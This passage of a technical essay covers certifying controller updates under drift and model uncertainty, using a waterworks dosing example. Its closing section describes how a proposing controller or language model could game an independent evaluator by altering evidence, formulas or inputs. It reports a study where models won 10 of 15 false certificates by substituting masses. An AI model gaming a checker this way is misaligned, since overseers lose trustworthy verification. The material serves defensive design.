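A limit on the daily rate of change does not cover a sudden jump, as Özgüler's simulation of abruptly reversing noise showed. The operators could add an allowance for the largest jump they consider possible, however old the evidence is. The allowance of 0.2 above would cover a single jump of 0.2 on the first day. They could also cancel every certificate when a known trigger occurs, such as the switch of reservoir outlet, but this works only for triggers they can observe at the time.

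A change in the cases met can affect a conformal set even if nothing about any individual case has changed. The damage depends on the total variation distance d between the old and new mixtures, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses an existing result to show that, with N calibration cases, the miss rate rises by at most

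N/(N + 1) × (2d − d²).

With 39 cases, 95% coverage and d = 0.05, the ceiling on misses rises from 5% to 14.5%. Only changes in the distribution of the robot's errors count towards d, so the robot can start farther from an obstacle without losing coverage if it still fails in the same situations.

The trials themselves can create unusual cases. *Online Causal Configuration for Networked Systems via Doubly Robust Steady-State Learning* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) studies networks in which an operator chooses an overall configuration and many local controllers adapt to it. To learn a configuration's effects, the operator makes the controllers try varied actions, which changes conditions throughout the network. Liu and Zhang prove that two systems can produce identical records under full exploration and still perform differently once exploration stops. Their error bound therefore has separate terms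 for the shift in conditions, drift over time and sampling error. More measurements reduce the sampling term, but the operator needs further assumptions or independent information to calibrate the other two.

The waterworks could have a similar problem if frequent changes of dose stir up the settling tanks. θ would then have one value during the trials and another under a steady dose, even if no time passed between the two.

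### When the update changes the system

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) examines controllers that keep a system within a safe region, using a margin r to allow for errors in the model. Engineers estimate r from runs under the old controller. But r determines the new controller, which takes the system to different states, where the model may be less accurate.

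One of their examples shows how this can make a system unsafe. The state x has to stay at or above zero. According to the model, a positive input raises x, but in the true system it lowers x. The controller that collected the data always applied a negative input, so x rose and every run was safe. The data gave a margin r that covered the model error under that controller. When x reaches zero under the new controller, the model and the margin require an input of at least r to push x upwards. In the true system, this input pushes x below zero, and the model error is at least 2r.

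They address this by limiting how much the model error can grow with each update and including that growth in the next margin. After each update, the engineers collect new runs under the current controller and re-estimate the margin. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) applies the same idea to a vehicle or robot moving among others that react to it. The next safety distance is the distance estimated under the current policy plus a bound on how much the policy change could alter the others' paths. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) instead restricts the update by limiting how much more likely any action can be under the new policy than under a policy already known to be safe.

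At the waterworks, suppose an increase of a could lower θ by up to 0.2a. The worst-case benefit becomes (0.608 − 0.2a)a − a²/2. This is −0.092 at a = 1, so the gate rejects that increase and accepts only those below about 0.87. The allowance grows with the size of the step, so the operators could make a smaller change and run new trials at the new dose before going further. The figure of 0.2 is an assumption, because trials around the old dose provide little information about the river's response at the new one.

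### Rechecking certificates at each decision

Setting an expiry date in advance means assuming the same drift in all conditions. Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, instead keep every certificate and check at each decision whether the controller may still use it. Their controller also keeps a safety margin for model error. It starts with a very cautious margin that the engineers know is safe, and collects evidence for smaller ones while the system runs.

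For each smaller margin, the hypothesis under test is that the model error exceeds the margin with probability at least α at every step. A running score, called an e-value, measures the evidence against this hypothesis. The score starts at 1. In one example with α = 0.1, each step multiplies it by 1.05 if the error stays within the margin and by 0.55 if it does not. If the hypothesis is true, the score can't grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. A score of 20 therefore certifies the margin. In the example, the score reaches 20 after 62 steps if the error never exceeds the margin. The operators can check the score after every step without weakening the guarantee.

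The certificate shows only that the risk was below α at some time during the test. It doesn't identify the time, and the risk may have risen since. In a simulated series of stock losses, the test certified one margin on day 725, when its risk was below 5%, but the risk later rose back above 5%.

To use a certificate now, the controller needs a bound on this rise. Trakas and colleagues compute one by comparing the present with every step of the test and taking the largest value of

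L_x × (change in state) + L_u × (change in input) + Δ.

The constants L_x and L_u limit how fast the risk can change with the system's state and the controller's input, and Δ covers changes in the disturbances. If the highest acceptable risk is α₀, the controller may use the certificate only while this bound is at most α₀ − α. It chooses the smallest margin that qualifies, or the most cautious one if none does. The controller keeps old certificates, so one that fails the check can qualify again when conditions return to those of the test. New tests also start at regular intervals and share the total error probability.

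The waterworks could do the same. The increase of a = 1 can tolerate a fall of 0.108 in θ. Each morning the operators could bound the fall using the age of the trials and the difference between that day's river temperature and the temperature during the trials. They would use the higher dose only while the bound was below 0.108, and return to the old dose otherwise.

Trakas and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot in a maze, with α₀ = 0.30 and α = 0.25. With coarse bounds on the rise in risk, the robot could rarely use its certificates. Its average margin was 97% of the most cautious one, and it took 54.4 seconds to reach the goal, the same as with no certificates. Taking account of the shape of nearby obstacles made almost no difference on its own. A tighter bound on the effect of changes in the robot's distance from obstacles cut the average margin to 62%. Combining both refinements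 with a tighter bound on the effect of changing disturbances cut the margin to 52% and the time to 51.3 seconds.

Lowering α to 0.20 left more room for drift, and the average margin with coarse bounds fell to 82%. With all the refinements combined, however, the average margin rose to 61%, probably because a certificate takes longer to obtain when α is lower. In these runs, the risk at the chosen margin never exceeded the 30% limit. But the controller had been given a correct bound on how fast the disturbances could change, which operators of a real system would have to find themselves.

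### Where the drift limit comes from

Physics sometimes determines part of the limit. Trakas and colleagues derive L_x and L_u from limits on how sharply the system responds to its state and input. At the waterworks, a large lake upstream would slow any change in the river's chemistry. Setting Δ still requires knowledge of the disturbances or data on them.

Rates of change estimated from past records can be too high or too low. Suppose the plant estimates θ every week with a standard error of 0.2. Even if θ never changes, the difference between successive estimates will have a standard deviation of 0.28. The largest weekly difference in a year of records would then greatly overstate the drift of a stable river, and it could understate the drift of a river that floods once in ten years.

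Mazzetto and Upfal describe estimating the drift as "often impossible" when each moment provides only one observation. Their algorithm doesn't need the drift rate. It compares the most recent r observations with the most recent 2r, doubles the window while the two agree closely enough, and stops when they differ too much. Its error is within a constant factor of the best error bound available when the drift is known. This is useful for fitting the learned controller, but the gate can't compute the error bound because it depends on the unknown drift. A large difference between the two windows gives only a lower bound on the drift, and the gate needs an upper bound.

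If nothing better is available, the operators have to use judgement, and they can start from the value of ν at which the decision changes. With week-old trials, a = 1 passes only if ν is below about 0.015 per day. The engineers can then consider whether θ could fall by 0.108, about a tenth of its estimated value, in a week, which is easier for them to judge than a drift rate with no starting point.

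### What monitoring can detect

The operators might prefer to watch for change and cancel certificates when they find it. They can detect changes in the inputs, such as the river's temperature and cloudiness, by measuring them, but those measurements may not reveal a change in how the outcome depends on the inputs. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) explains that if the distribution of the inputs stays the same, so does the distribution of anything computed from them alone. When its tests changed only the link between inputs and outcomes, none of the monitoring measures changed.

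Outcomes can reveal such changes, but they may arrive late. In a simulation in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), the precision of a classifier (the share of its positive predictions that were correct) fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, and no monitor that lacked outcomes reliably signaled the decline. A monitor with immediate outcomes raised an alarm soon after the decline began, but when outcomes arrived a month late, it raised none during the simulated period of about 34 days. The detector in *What Changed?* (2026) needed 1,300 samples to find a changed relationship when outcomes were immediate, 2,300 when they arrived 1,000 samples late, and 3,300 when they arrived 2,000 samples late.

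Even with a reliable monitor, we therefore need to allow for drift before the alarm. If θ falls by 0.05 a day and the alarm takes a week, θ will have fallen by 0.35 before anyone cancels the certificate, more than three times the drop that a = 1 can tolerate.

Outcomes alone don't always reveal a change. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) cites a proof that no detector based only on a model's losses can find every kind of drift. At the waterworks, clarity readings at a constant dose don't show what an extra unit of coagulant would do, so the operators would have to keep varying the dose to monitor θ.

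*The Window Dilemma* (2026) argues that a detector compares samples someone has chosen to group together, so an alarm shows only that those groups look different. Conditions that occur rarely may produce too little data to be detected. An alarm is a good reason to suspend a certificate, but the absence of one does not show that θ has stayed within the allowance.

### The same past with different futures

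*Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (Lanotte, 2026) shows that no analysis of past data can remove the need for an assumption about the future. It concerns rules for monitoring a process over time, such as one that hospital staff should respond to a low-oxygen alarm within a set period. An AI system may propose a revised rule, and a separate governor decides whether to activate it. After choosing a candidate revision, the governor collects new outcomes, computes a lower bound on the average probability of success while they were being collected, and activates the candidate if the bound is high enough. A drift alarm can start the search for a revision, but it does not count as evidence for activating one.

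The certificate covers only the outcomes that the governor used. Lanotte points out that two processes can have different success probabilities after activation even if they produced the same observations up to that point. The governor must make the same decision for both, because identical observations give identical bounds.

The same is true of two rivers that both have θ = 1.0 throughout the trials. The first river stays the same, but a mine upstream on the second starts discharging waste the morning after the trials end, and θ there falls to 0.3. The trial records are identical, so the gate accepts a = 1 at both plants. The first plant gains 0.5 and the second loses 0.2. Larger trials or a better statistical method would not have distinguished the two rivers.

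Lanotte fills the gap with assumptions about regimes, which are periods when the process behaves consistently and each rule has a fixed probability of success. If the certification outcomes all come from one regime, the bound applies to a rule's probability of success in that regime. Extending the bound to future cases also requires assuming that the regime persists after activation.

Averages can hide a change of regime. Lanotte constructs two regimes in which a revised rule has the same overall success rate. In the first, the rule succeeds in 99% of the cases the designer marked as critical, and in the second it fails in all of them. A governor that monitors only the overall rate could not detect this change, so Lanotte's version certifies the critical cases separately.

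The drift allowance ν assumes that θ can move steadily but not jump. A fixed regime instead assumes that θ stays constant until the regime ends, and places no limit on how it changes afterward. If the operators were unwilling to assume either, the gate would have to test each update against every physically possible value of θ. If θ could be zero, the gate would reject every increase in coagulant, because at that value the extra coagulant would have a cost and no effect.

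## Bounding the worst-case benefit over the incumbent

Once the confidence set includes its drift allowance, the evaluator has to find the smallest benefit over all values in the set. At the waterworks this took one line of arithmetic, because we wrote the benefit as a formula in θ. More often the designer has a model that gives each controller's performance separately, and has to decide how to compare the two.

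### Comparing both controllers at the same parameter value

Suppose the data have ruled out all but two parameter values. The table shows how the incumbent and two proposals would score at each.

| | Score at first value | Score at second value |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 8 | 3 |
| Proposal A | 10 | 4 |
| Proposal B | 5 | 4 |

Proposal A scores 2 more than the incumbent at the first value of θ and 1 more at the second, so the gate should accept it. An evaluator that bounds the two controllers separately would reject it, because it would compare A's lowest score, 4, with the incumbent's highest, 8, even though those scores occur at different values of θ and the plant has only one.

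Comparing the two worst cases causes the opposite mistake. Proposal B's lowest score is 4 and the incumbent's is 3, so this test accepts B, even though B scores 3 less than the incumbent if the first parameter value is the true one.

Write f(θ) for the proposal's score and g(θ) for the incumbent's. Then

min f − max g ≤ min (f − g) ≤ min f − min g.

The middle quantity is the worst-case benefit. The left side never exceeds it, so using separate bounds is safe but can reject helpful changes. Comparing worst cases gives the right side, which can overstate the benefit and let harmful changes through. From left to right, the three values are −4, 1 and 1 for A, and −4, −3 and 1 for B.

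Separate bounds can be much stricter than necessary. In the earlier example, the present dose scores 4θ − 3, which ranges from −0.568 to 2.568 over the confidence interval. The increase a = 1 scores between −0.460 and 3.460. A test using separate bounds rejects the increase because its lowest score is below the present dose's highest, even though it scores at least 0.108 more than the present dose at every θ in the interval. The same test would not even accept the present dose as equal to itself. It would accept a = 1 only if the interval were about seven times narrower, which would take about fifty times as many trials.

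Petrik and colleagues give an example in which the best policy fails a test that bounds each policy's return separately. The baseline makes a poor choice in a state whose consequences are well understood, then a good choice in a state where the outcome is very uncertain. The best policy corrects the first choice and keeps the second. It earns 11 if the uncertain outcome is good and −9 if it is bad, while the baseline earns 10 or −10. The baseline is kept under the separate test because the best policy's worst return, −9, is below the baseline's best return, 10. Comparing the policies under the same outcome gives a gain of 1 either way, because the uncertain outcome affects both equally.

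### Robust baseline regret

Petrik and colleagues develop the paired comparison for Markov decision processes, in which a system moves between states with probabilities that depend on the action, and each step brings a reward. The return ρ is the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. The unknown parameter, which they write ξ, is the whole table of transition probabilities. For each state x and action a, the absolute differences between the true and estimated probabilities, summed over all possible next states, can total at most e(x, a).

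With baseline policy π_B, they look for the policy π that achieves

max over π of min over ξ of [ρ(π, ξ) − ρ(π_B, ξ)].

Both returns use the same ξ. The error bound e depends on how many times each action appears in each state in the data. With 10 states, 4 actions and 95% coverage, 100 observations of an action in a state give an e of about 0.52. The largest possible value is 2.

The policy with the largest worst-case benefit may have to be random. In one of their examples, there are two possible models and two actions. The first action beats the baseline by 1 under one model and ties under the other, and the second action does the reverse. Each action has a worst-case benefit of zero, so a gate that requires a strict gain rejects both. Choosing between them by coin toss gives an expected benefit of 0.5 under either model, so the gate accepts it. The guarantee covers only the average over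 coin tosses, and a single toss may bring no gain.

Petrik and colleagues also bound how far the solution can fall short of the truly best policy. Their bound depends on the model error only in the situations that the best policy and the baseline meet. The corresponding bound for optimizing the estimated model uses the largest error anywhere. Even so, their bound is often too loose to help. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, it equals 180 times the sum of the two policies' average errors. An average error of 0.1 for each policy gives a bound of 36, but no two returns can differ by more than 20. The guarantee that the solution is at least as good as the baseline is then the tighter limit.

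### Why the worst case can be hard to compute

An adversary who wants to lower the return of a single policy can choose the worst transitions in each state separately, working from later states to earlier ones. Lowering the difference between two policies' returns is harder, because the adversary wants transitions that are bad for the proposal and good for the baseline, but the same transitions affect both policies wherever they take the same action. Whether a choice in one state widens or narrows the difference depends on the choices in all the other states.

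Petrik and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with its size. They start from a standard hard problem in logic, which is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies a formula such as (a or b or not c) and (not a or d or b). They then construct a system in which choosing the transitions amounts to choosing an assignment, and the difference in returns falls to −2 exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula. A fast method for finding the worst case would therefore also solve the logic problem.

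The proof covers a fixed proposal, so the evaluator can face this difficulty even though it never has to search for a good policy.

The problem becomes easy when the consequences of the baseline's actions are known exactly, because the baseline's return is then a constant and the best policy is the one with the highest worst-case return. Petrik and colleagues base their approximation on this case. They set the error bound e to zero for every action the baseline would take, leave it unchanged for all others, and solve the resulting problem. They argue that the data often come from running the baseline, so its transitions are well estimated, and that errors in those transitions tend to affect the baseline and the new policy alike.

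The approximation loses the strict guarantee because the reduced set may exclude the true model. Suppose the data show that a proposal's return is 5 and the baseline's is between 3 and 6, with an estimate of 4. Treating the estimate as exact gives a benefit of 1, but the worst-case benefit is −1. A gate could still use the approximation to find promising proposals if it checks each one with a valid lower bound.

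### Tests of the approximation

Petrik and colleagues compared the approximation with three alternatives. One optimized for the estimated model, one used separate bounds, and one lowered each action's reward according to the model error.

In the first experiment, a company guided customers through a website. The 36 states combined twelve stages of the interaction with three customer states, such as levels of satisfaction. The company had four actions for changing the stage or the customer state, but they could fail. The baseline was the best policy that ignored the customer's state. The researchers varied the number of samples used to build the model and averaged the results over 40 runs. With few samples, the approximation improved on the baseline by clearly more than the other methods did, while optimizing for the estimated model could produce a policy much worse than the baseline. The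 data came from a policy that chose actions at random, so the approximation did well without the extra data on the baseline that should justify it.

The second experiment concerned buying and selling energy with a battery. Charge, trade size and price each had ten levels. Because the battery's physics was known, the uncertainty covered only movements between the ten price levels, rather than all 1,000 combinations of state and action. The baseline came from a simpler model with three price levels. The approximation performed best in most cases, although each result averages only five runs. The averages also don't show how often a single run ended with a policy worse than the baseline, which is the failure a gate has to limit.

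### When checking the corners is enough

Many evaluators face easier problems than a general Markov decision process. If the benefit is linear in θ, as at the waterworks, its minimum over an interval is at one end. If the benefit is linear or concave (curving downwards) and the confidence set is a polytope, the minimum is at a corner. Every point of the polytope is a weighted average of the corners, and a concave function at that point is at least the same weighted average of its corner values, which is at least the smallest of them. The evaluator only has to compute the benefit at each corner and take the smallest.

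This is why two calculations were enough for the feedback controller whose data could not separate a from b. The incumbent's variance was the same at every pair on the line, and the proposal's variance was convex in b. The benefit, or reduction in variance, was therefore concave in b, so its minimum had to lie at b = 0.5 or b = 2.5.

A box with 20 parameters has over a million corners. When the benefit is linear, linear programming finds the lowest one without listing them all. Over a confidence ellipsoid there is a formula. If the benefit is k + gᵀθ, its minimum is

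k + gᵀθ̂ − √(q gᵀVg).

When the operators were also unsure of the penalty coefficient c, the benefit of a = 1 was θ − c/2, so k = 0 and g = (1, −0.5). The formula gives a worst-case benefit of 0.5 − √(5.99 × 0.018), or 0.17, the same value we found for the ellipse.

Corners can mislead badly when the benefit curves upwards. Suppose

Δ = (θ − 0.5)² − 0.1, with θ between 0 and 1.

The benefit is 0.15 at both ends of the range, so an evaluator that checks only the ends accepts the update. But the benefit is −0.1 at θ = 0.5, and the update does harm whenever θ is between about 0.18 and 0.82, which is 63% of the range.

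This function is convex, so a convex optimization program can find its minimum by moving downhill from any starting point without getting stuck in a shallower dip. If the program stops slightly early, the value it has reached is higher than the minimum. The evaluator needs a lower bound, which a tangent provides because a convex function never falls below its tangents. If the program stops at θ = 0.45, the benefit there is −0.0975 and the slope is −0.1. Following the tangent to θ = 1 gives −0.1525, so the minimum lies between −0.1525 and −0.0975.

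Subtracting the incumbent's score from the proposal's at each parameter value can lose a convenient shape that both scores have. If the proposal scores −θ² and the incumbent −2θ², both scores are concave, but the benefit is θ², which is convex. The designer therefore has to check the shape of the difference itself.

### Bounding whole intervals

If the benefit is neither concave nor convex, the evaluator can divide the confidence set into pieces and compute a lower bound for each. The method works for any shape, but a convex example makes the steps easy to check. Take

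Δ = θ² − θ + 0.3, with θ between 0 and 1.

The true minimum of Δ is 0.05, at θ = 0.5. Over the whole range, θ² is at least 0 and −θ is at least −1, so bounding each term separately shows only that Δ is at least −0.7. This bound is far too low because it uses θ = 0 in the θ² term and θ = 1 in the −θ term, much as separate bounds on the two controllers use different values of θ for each.

This mismatch shrinks on smaller pieces. On a piece from l to u, the bound is l² − u + 0.3. If the evaluator keeps halving only the pieces whose bounds are not yet positive, it needs 29 calculations to show that the benefit is positive everywhere, and the narrowest pieces are 1/32 wide. If the designer first rewrites the benefit as (θ − 0.5)² + 0.05, so that θ appears only once, a single calculation gives the exact minimum. It therefore helps to cancel whatever the two controllers have in common before computing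 any bounds.

*Globally Certified Invariant-Ellipsoid Control from Data* (Dinh, Dogadin and Peregudin, 2026) uses subdivision to choose a design setting α between 0 and 1. The cost function is the product of two factors, one that never increases with α and another, 1/(1 − α), that always increases. On an interval from α₁ to α₂, the first factor is smallest at α₂ and the second at α₁, so the product of these two minimums is a lower bound on the cost over the whole interval.

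The search repeatedly halves the interval with the smallest bound and evaluates the cost at its midpoint. It stops when the smallest bound is within a chosen tolerance of the best cost found so far. Dinh and colleagues prove that the search stops after finitely many steps. In their example, with a tolerance of 0.001, the search evaluated 92 settings and placed the minimum cost between about 0.3046 and 0.3056.

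An evaluator could run the same kind of search over θ, using the benefit instead of the cost. It could often stop sooner, because it needs only the sign of the minimum. It can refuse the update as soon as one tested value gives a negative benefit, and accept it once every piece has a positive lower bound on the benefit. The proof by Dinh and colleagues assumes exact data and exact arithmetic, so a real evaluator should leave a margin for rounding.

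A grid is simpler to program. Suppose the benefit changes by at most L per unit of θ, where L is called a Lipschitz constant. If the grid points are h apart and include both ends of the range, every value of θ lies within h/2 of a grid point, so the true minimum is at least the lowest benefit on the grid minus Lh/2. For the function above, L is 1. A spacing of 0.05 gives 21 points with a lowest benefit of 0.05, so the bound is 0.05 − 0.025 = 0.025. With a spacing of 0.1, the bound is zero and the gate rejects the update.

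With five parameters, a grid of 21 points per parameter already requires about 4 million evaluations. The constant also has to be a proven upper limit on the slope. If the designer estimates it from the steepest slope between tested points, the grid and the correction can both miss a sharp dip between two of those points.

### Bounding performance over time

A controller's performance often depends on a long sequence of states and may have no formula. In *Robust-Adaptive Control of Linear Systems*, Leurent, Efimov and Maillard compute lower and upper limits on the state at each future time that hold for every θ in the confidence set and every allowed disturbance. They take the lowest reward within the limits at each step and prove that the discounted sum of these rewards never exceeds the worst-case return.

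The bound can be much lower than the true worst case. The limits on the state form a box, which may contain states that no θ could produce. Adding up the lowest reward at each step can also combine outcomes that never occur together. If two steps bring rewards of 1 and 0 under one parameter value and 0 and 1 under another, both values give a total of 1, but the sum of the lowest rewards is 0. The calculation also allows θ to change within the set during the run. This makes the bound looser when θ is fixed, but keeps it valid if θ drifts inside the set.

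Leurent and colleagues tested the method in 100 simulations of steering around obstacles with unknown friction. A planner that used the bound never collided, and its return averaged 13.0 with a low of 10.4. A planner that relied on the estimated friction averaged 13.8, but it collided in 4% of the simulations and its lowest return was 2.8.

These bounds apply to absolute performance, but a gate needs a bound on the difference from the incumbent. Subtracting an upper bound on the incumbent's return would bring back the problem with separate bounds. Predicting both controllers together doesn't solve it, because a box of limits does not record which of the proposal's states go with which of the incumbent's.

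In a linear system, the designer could instead predict the gap between the two states. If both controllers follow planned sequences of inputs and face the same disturbances, the disturbances cancel, and the gap depends only on θ and the difference between the inputs. When the reward is linear in the state, bounds on the gap directly give bounds on the benefit.

### What sampled parameter values can show

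Random sampling is not a safe substitute for these bounds. If we accept the proposal because it outperforms the incumbent at every sampled parameter value, we may overstate its worst-case benefit but never understate it, since the lowest benefit in a sample cannot be below the lowest in the whole set.

The harmful region can be easy to miss when there are many parameters. Suppose a proposal with ten uncertain parameters does harm only if all ten lie in the lower half of their ranges. That region is 1/1,024 of the set, so a thousand values drawn uniformly at random have about a 38% chance of missing it. Searching deliberately for bad values is more efficient, but it can still miss the worst one. One value with a negative benefit is enough to justify refusing the proposal, but accepting it requires a bound that covers every value.

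Leurent and colleagues make a similar objection to an earlier control method that relied on simulated runs. The runs reach only some of the possible states, so they don't provide a guarantee.

Sampling does support a different kind of promise if the values come from the same distribution as the conditions the controller will meet. Suppose the evaluator draws N conditions independently and records the lowest benefit. Let ε be the probability that a new condition gives a still lower benefit. Then, with confidence 1 − η,

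ε ≤ 1 − η^(1/N).

The probability that N sampled conditions all fall outside the worst fraction ε is (1 − ε)^N. For example, if a proposal beats the incumbent in all 299 sampled conditions, we can be 95% confident that it would fail to do so in at most 1% of new ones.

Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, extend this result to conditions that are only partly known. One of their simulated tasks was to fly a drone past obstacles in varying weather. They trained a policy on 300 sampled environments and checked it on 300 others, estimating its performance in each from up to a million flights. The policy had at least a 71% chance of completing the task in every checked environment. With 99% confidence, the probability that its chance of success would be below 71% in a new environment was at most 2.7%. If they had known its performance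 in each environment exactly, the formula above would have given 1.5%. When they tested the policy in 1,000 new environments, its chance of success was below 71% in 0.3% of them.

The drone flies in new weather every time, so a small share of bad conditions is a meaningful risk. A water company planning to install one controller at many plants could use the result the same way, by sampling plants and measuring the benefit at each.

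A single plant has one fixed θ, and a confidence set doesn't make some values in it more likely than others. If the evaluator samples evenly from the set, the 1% is a share of the set's volume, and the true θ may lie in that share.

### Stability under every model, lower cost on average

*Data-Driven LQR with Uncertainty Refinement and Domain Randomization* (Modares, 2026) combines a complete check with a sampled one. The method improves a controller's gain K in steps. The cost is the long-run average of a weighted sum of squared states and inputs. A gain is stable for a model if disturbances die out.

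To prove stability over many models at once, an engineer can look for a region around the target that shrinks at every step. Such a region is called a stability certificate. Modares shows with a small example why one certificate may not be enough. The system has two state variables and an unknown η between 0 and 1:

x₁(t+1) = 0.4 x₁(t) + (1 − η) x₂(t)

x₂(t+1) = η x₁(t) + 0.4 x₂(t)

For every fixed η, the system is stable, and in the long run its state shrinks by at least 10% per step. But if η alternated between 0 and 1, the state could grow by about 30% every two steps. A region that shrank under both values would also shrink under the alternation, so a search for a single region that certifies stability over the whole range would fail.

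Modares therefore divides the range at 0.35, 0.5 and 0.65 and gives each of the four parts its own certificate. For η between 0 and 0.35, the size of the state is the larger of 0.595|x₁| and |x₂|. One step multiplies this size by at most the larger of

0.4 + 0.595(1 − η) and 0.4 + η/0.595.

Both expressions are linear in η, so we only need to check the ends of the part, where the larger of the two is 0.995 at one end and 0.988 at the other. The size therefore shrinks by at least 0.5% at every step. Different scalings of the two variables give the same guarantee on the other three parts. If η can jump from one part to another while the controller runs, the four certificates no longer prove stability.

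The full method divides the set of possible models in the same way. Once the certificates are fixed, the conditions for stability are linear in K, so engineers can check them at the corners of each part. In a simulated system with three state variables, one family of certificates produced 6,672 combinations to check, which reduced to 21 inequalities on the three numbers in K. Any gain that satisfies all 21 keeps the system stable under every model in the set.

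The method then draws a fixed batch of models and looks for a change of gain that lowers their average cost. If the change would leave the certified region, the method replaces it with the best one inside. It also chooses a step length that keeps the average cost from rising. Modares proves that this holds at every step and that every gain along the way is stable for the whole set.

In the simulation, the batch contained 40 models, and two poorly known coefficients could each lie between 0.05 and 0.95. The method stopped after 97 steps, all of which needed the stability correction. Modares compared it with a method without certificates that lowered the average cost over sampled models. The table shows the largest growth factor per step for each final gain, and a factor above 1 means the system is unstable.

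| | 20,000 sampled models | Whole set |
|---|---|---|
| Without certificates | 0.96 | 1.11 |
| With certificates | below 1 | 0.98 |

The gain found without certificates passed every sampled test but was unstable for some models in the set. These models lie in a corner where both coefficients are large, which the sampling distribution almost never reached. By the formula for sampled conditions, 20,000 stable results imply with 95% confidence that less than 0.015% of models from that distribution are unstable, but this does not guarantee stability for a system in the corner. The certified gain is stable there too, but its average cost is 8.2% higher.

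Even the certified method guarantees less than the gate does. It guarantees stability under every model in the batch, but it guarantees a lower cost only on average, so the cost in the true model can still rise. If a change lowers the cost by 1 unit in 39 models and raises it by 20 in the fortieth, the average over all 40 still falls by 0.475. If the fortieth model is the true one, the system remains stable but performs worse than before. Modares acknowledges that an average can't control the cost in one particular model, and adds a term for the largest amount by which any model's cost can exceed the average. This bounds the true cost, but it doesn't compare the new gain with the old one under the same model.

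Modares's derivation could support a stricter test, because it bounds the change in cost for each model in the set before averaging. An evaluator could make the paired comparison by accepting a step only if this bound showed a saving under every model.

It would also have to treat the noise as uncertain, because the costs in these bounds are calculated using the largest noise the data allow. In the simulation, the assumed noise variances were about 1.35, 0.88 and 0.16 for the three state variables, while the true variance was 0.02 for each. A change that reduces fluctuations in the first variable but increases them in the third could lower the cost under the assumed noise and raise it under the true noise.

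## Keeping the evaluator separate and handling many proposals

The gate's guarantee doesn't depend on how the controller produced its proposal, so the controller can be opaque or badly trained. But the controller must not be able to change the evidence, the benefit formula or the confidence set.

### What the controller must not change

At the dosing plant, the controller could get a harmful dose accepted if it controlled any one of the trial data, the benefit formula, or the set of θ values. If it could run ten sets of trials and submit only the one with the highest estimate, the chance that the interval lies entirely above the true θ would rise from 2.5% to 22%. If it could halve the penalty in the benefit formula, the gate would accept increases of up to 2.43 instead of 1.216. If it could delete every θ below 0.8 from the set, the limit would rise to 1.6.

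The controller may still read all three. If it reads the set and proposes an increase of 1.21, just under the limit, that increase still helps at every value in the set. The evaluator's result does not depend on why the controller chose that increase, although the choice may carry information about hidden conditions.

The evaluator can also lose its independence if one of its inputs comes from the proposer. In *Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models*, Vyas and Stoev (2026) had language models propose designs for a conventional physics program to check. In one task, they asked the model to verify that two orbiting bodies, with masses fixed at 36 and 29 solar masses, had a chirp mass of 50. The chirp mass is a combination of the two masses that governs the gravitational waves they emit. Its true value is 28.1, so the correct response was to refuse.

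In the first version of the system, the model supplied the masses as well as the claimed chirp mass. It could therefore submit a different pair, such as two bodies of 57.4 each, whose chirp mass is 50. The checker's arithmetic was correct, but it certified the wrong pair. The instruction to keep the masses fixed was only in the model's prompt, which the checker never received.

On three tasks of this kind, the model obtained a false certificate in 10 of 15 trials. Vyas and Stoev then made the checker read the fixed masses from the task and calculate the chirp mass itself. They saw no false certificates in 80 trials, which covered two language models, five areas of physics and a deliberate software fault. These trials mainly test the programming, because the model no longer had any way to enter those values. On tasks that did have a solution, the stronger model obtained certificates for 44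 of 50 and the weaker one for 33, so a poor proposer produced fewer useful designs but didn't reduce safety. The certificates still depend on the checker's equations, so a drug formulation that satisfies them can fail in a laboratory if they omit a force that matters.

The waterworks could make the same mistake with the current dose. Suppose the plant has already raised the dose by 0.8, but the filters are still tuned to the original level. A further increase of 1 has a benefit of θ − 1.3, which is −0.3 at the estimate. If the controller reports that the dose has not changed, the evaluator calculates θ − 0.5 and accepts the increase. The evaluator should therefore read the current dose from the pump.

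### One confidence set for every proposal

A learned controller may make hundreds of proposals. If the evaluator checks them all against the same confidence set, the gate can accept a harmful change only if the set misses θ. The probability of any harmful acceptance is therefore at most 5%, however many proposals the controller makes, even if it chooses them based on the data and every earlier refusal.

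Each acceptance changes the incumbent, so the evaluator has to compare the next proposal with the new one. If the filters stay tuned to the original dose, moving from an increase of a to a larger increase of b has a benefit of

(b − a)(θ − (a + b)/2).

With the interval from 0.608 to 1.392, this move passes if a + b is below 1.216. The controller could go from 0 to 0.2, then to 0.5 and then to 0.7, and each step would improve performance if the set contains θ. The gate would also accept a move straight from 0 to 1, but it would then refuse every further change in either direction until new data narrowed the set.

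When a shared set misses θ, the gate can accept many harmful changes. If the true θ is 0.4 and the interval starts at 0.7, the gate accepts any increase of between 0.8 and 1.4 from the original dose, and all of them do harm. The 5% limits the chance that the set misses θ, but not the number of harmful changes accepted when it does.

A set that protects every possible proposal can also require a larger estimated benefit. If there are ten parameters and the benefit is linear in them, a proposal passes under the 95% ellipsoid only if its estimated benefit is at least 4.28 standard errors above zero. A single proposal chosen before the trials needs only 1.645. If the engineers list 100 proposals in advance and divide the 5% equally among them, each needs 3.29. The ellipsoid has the lower threshold only when the list exceeds about 5,300 proposals. But the engineers must fix the list before anyone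 sees the data, while the ellipsoid allows the controller to choose a proposal afterwards.

Using the shared set also requires a model that predicts the benefit of every proposal from the same θ. If the proposals are new versions of a neural network, there may be no such model, in which case the evaluator has to test each version directly.

### When each proposal gets its own test

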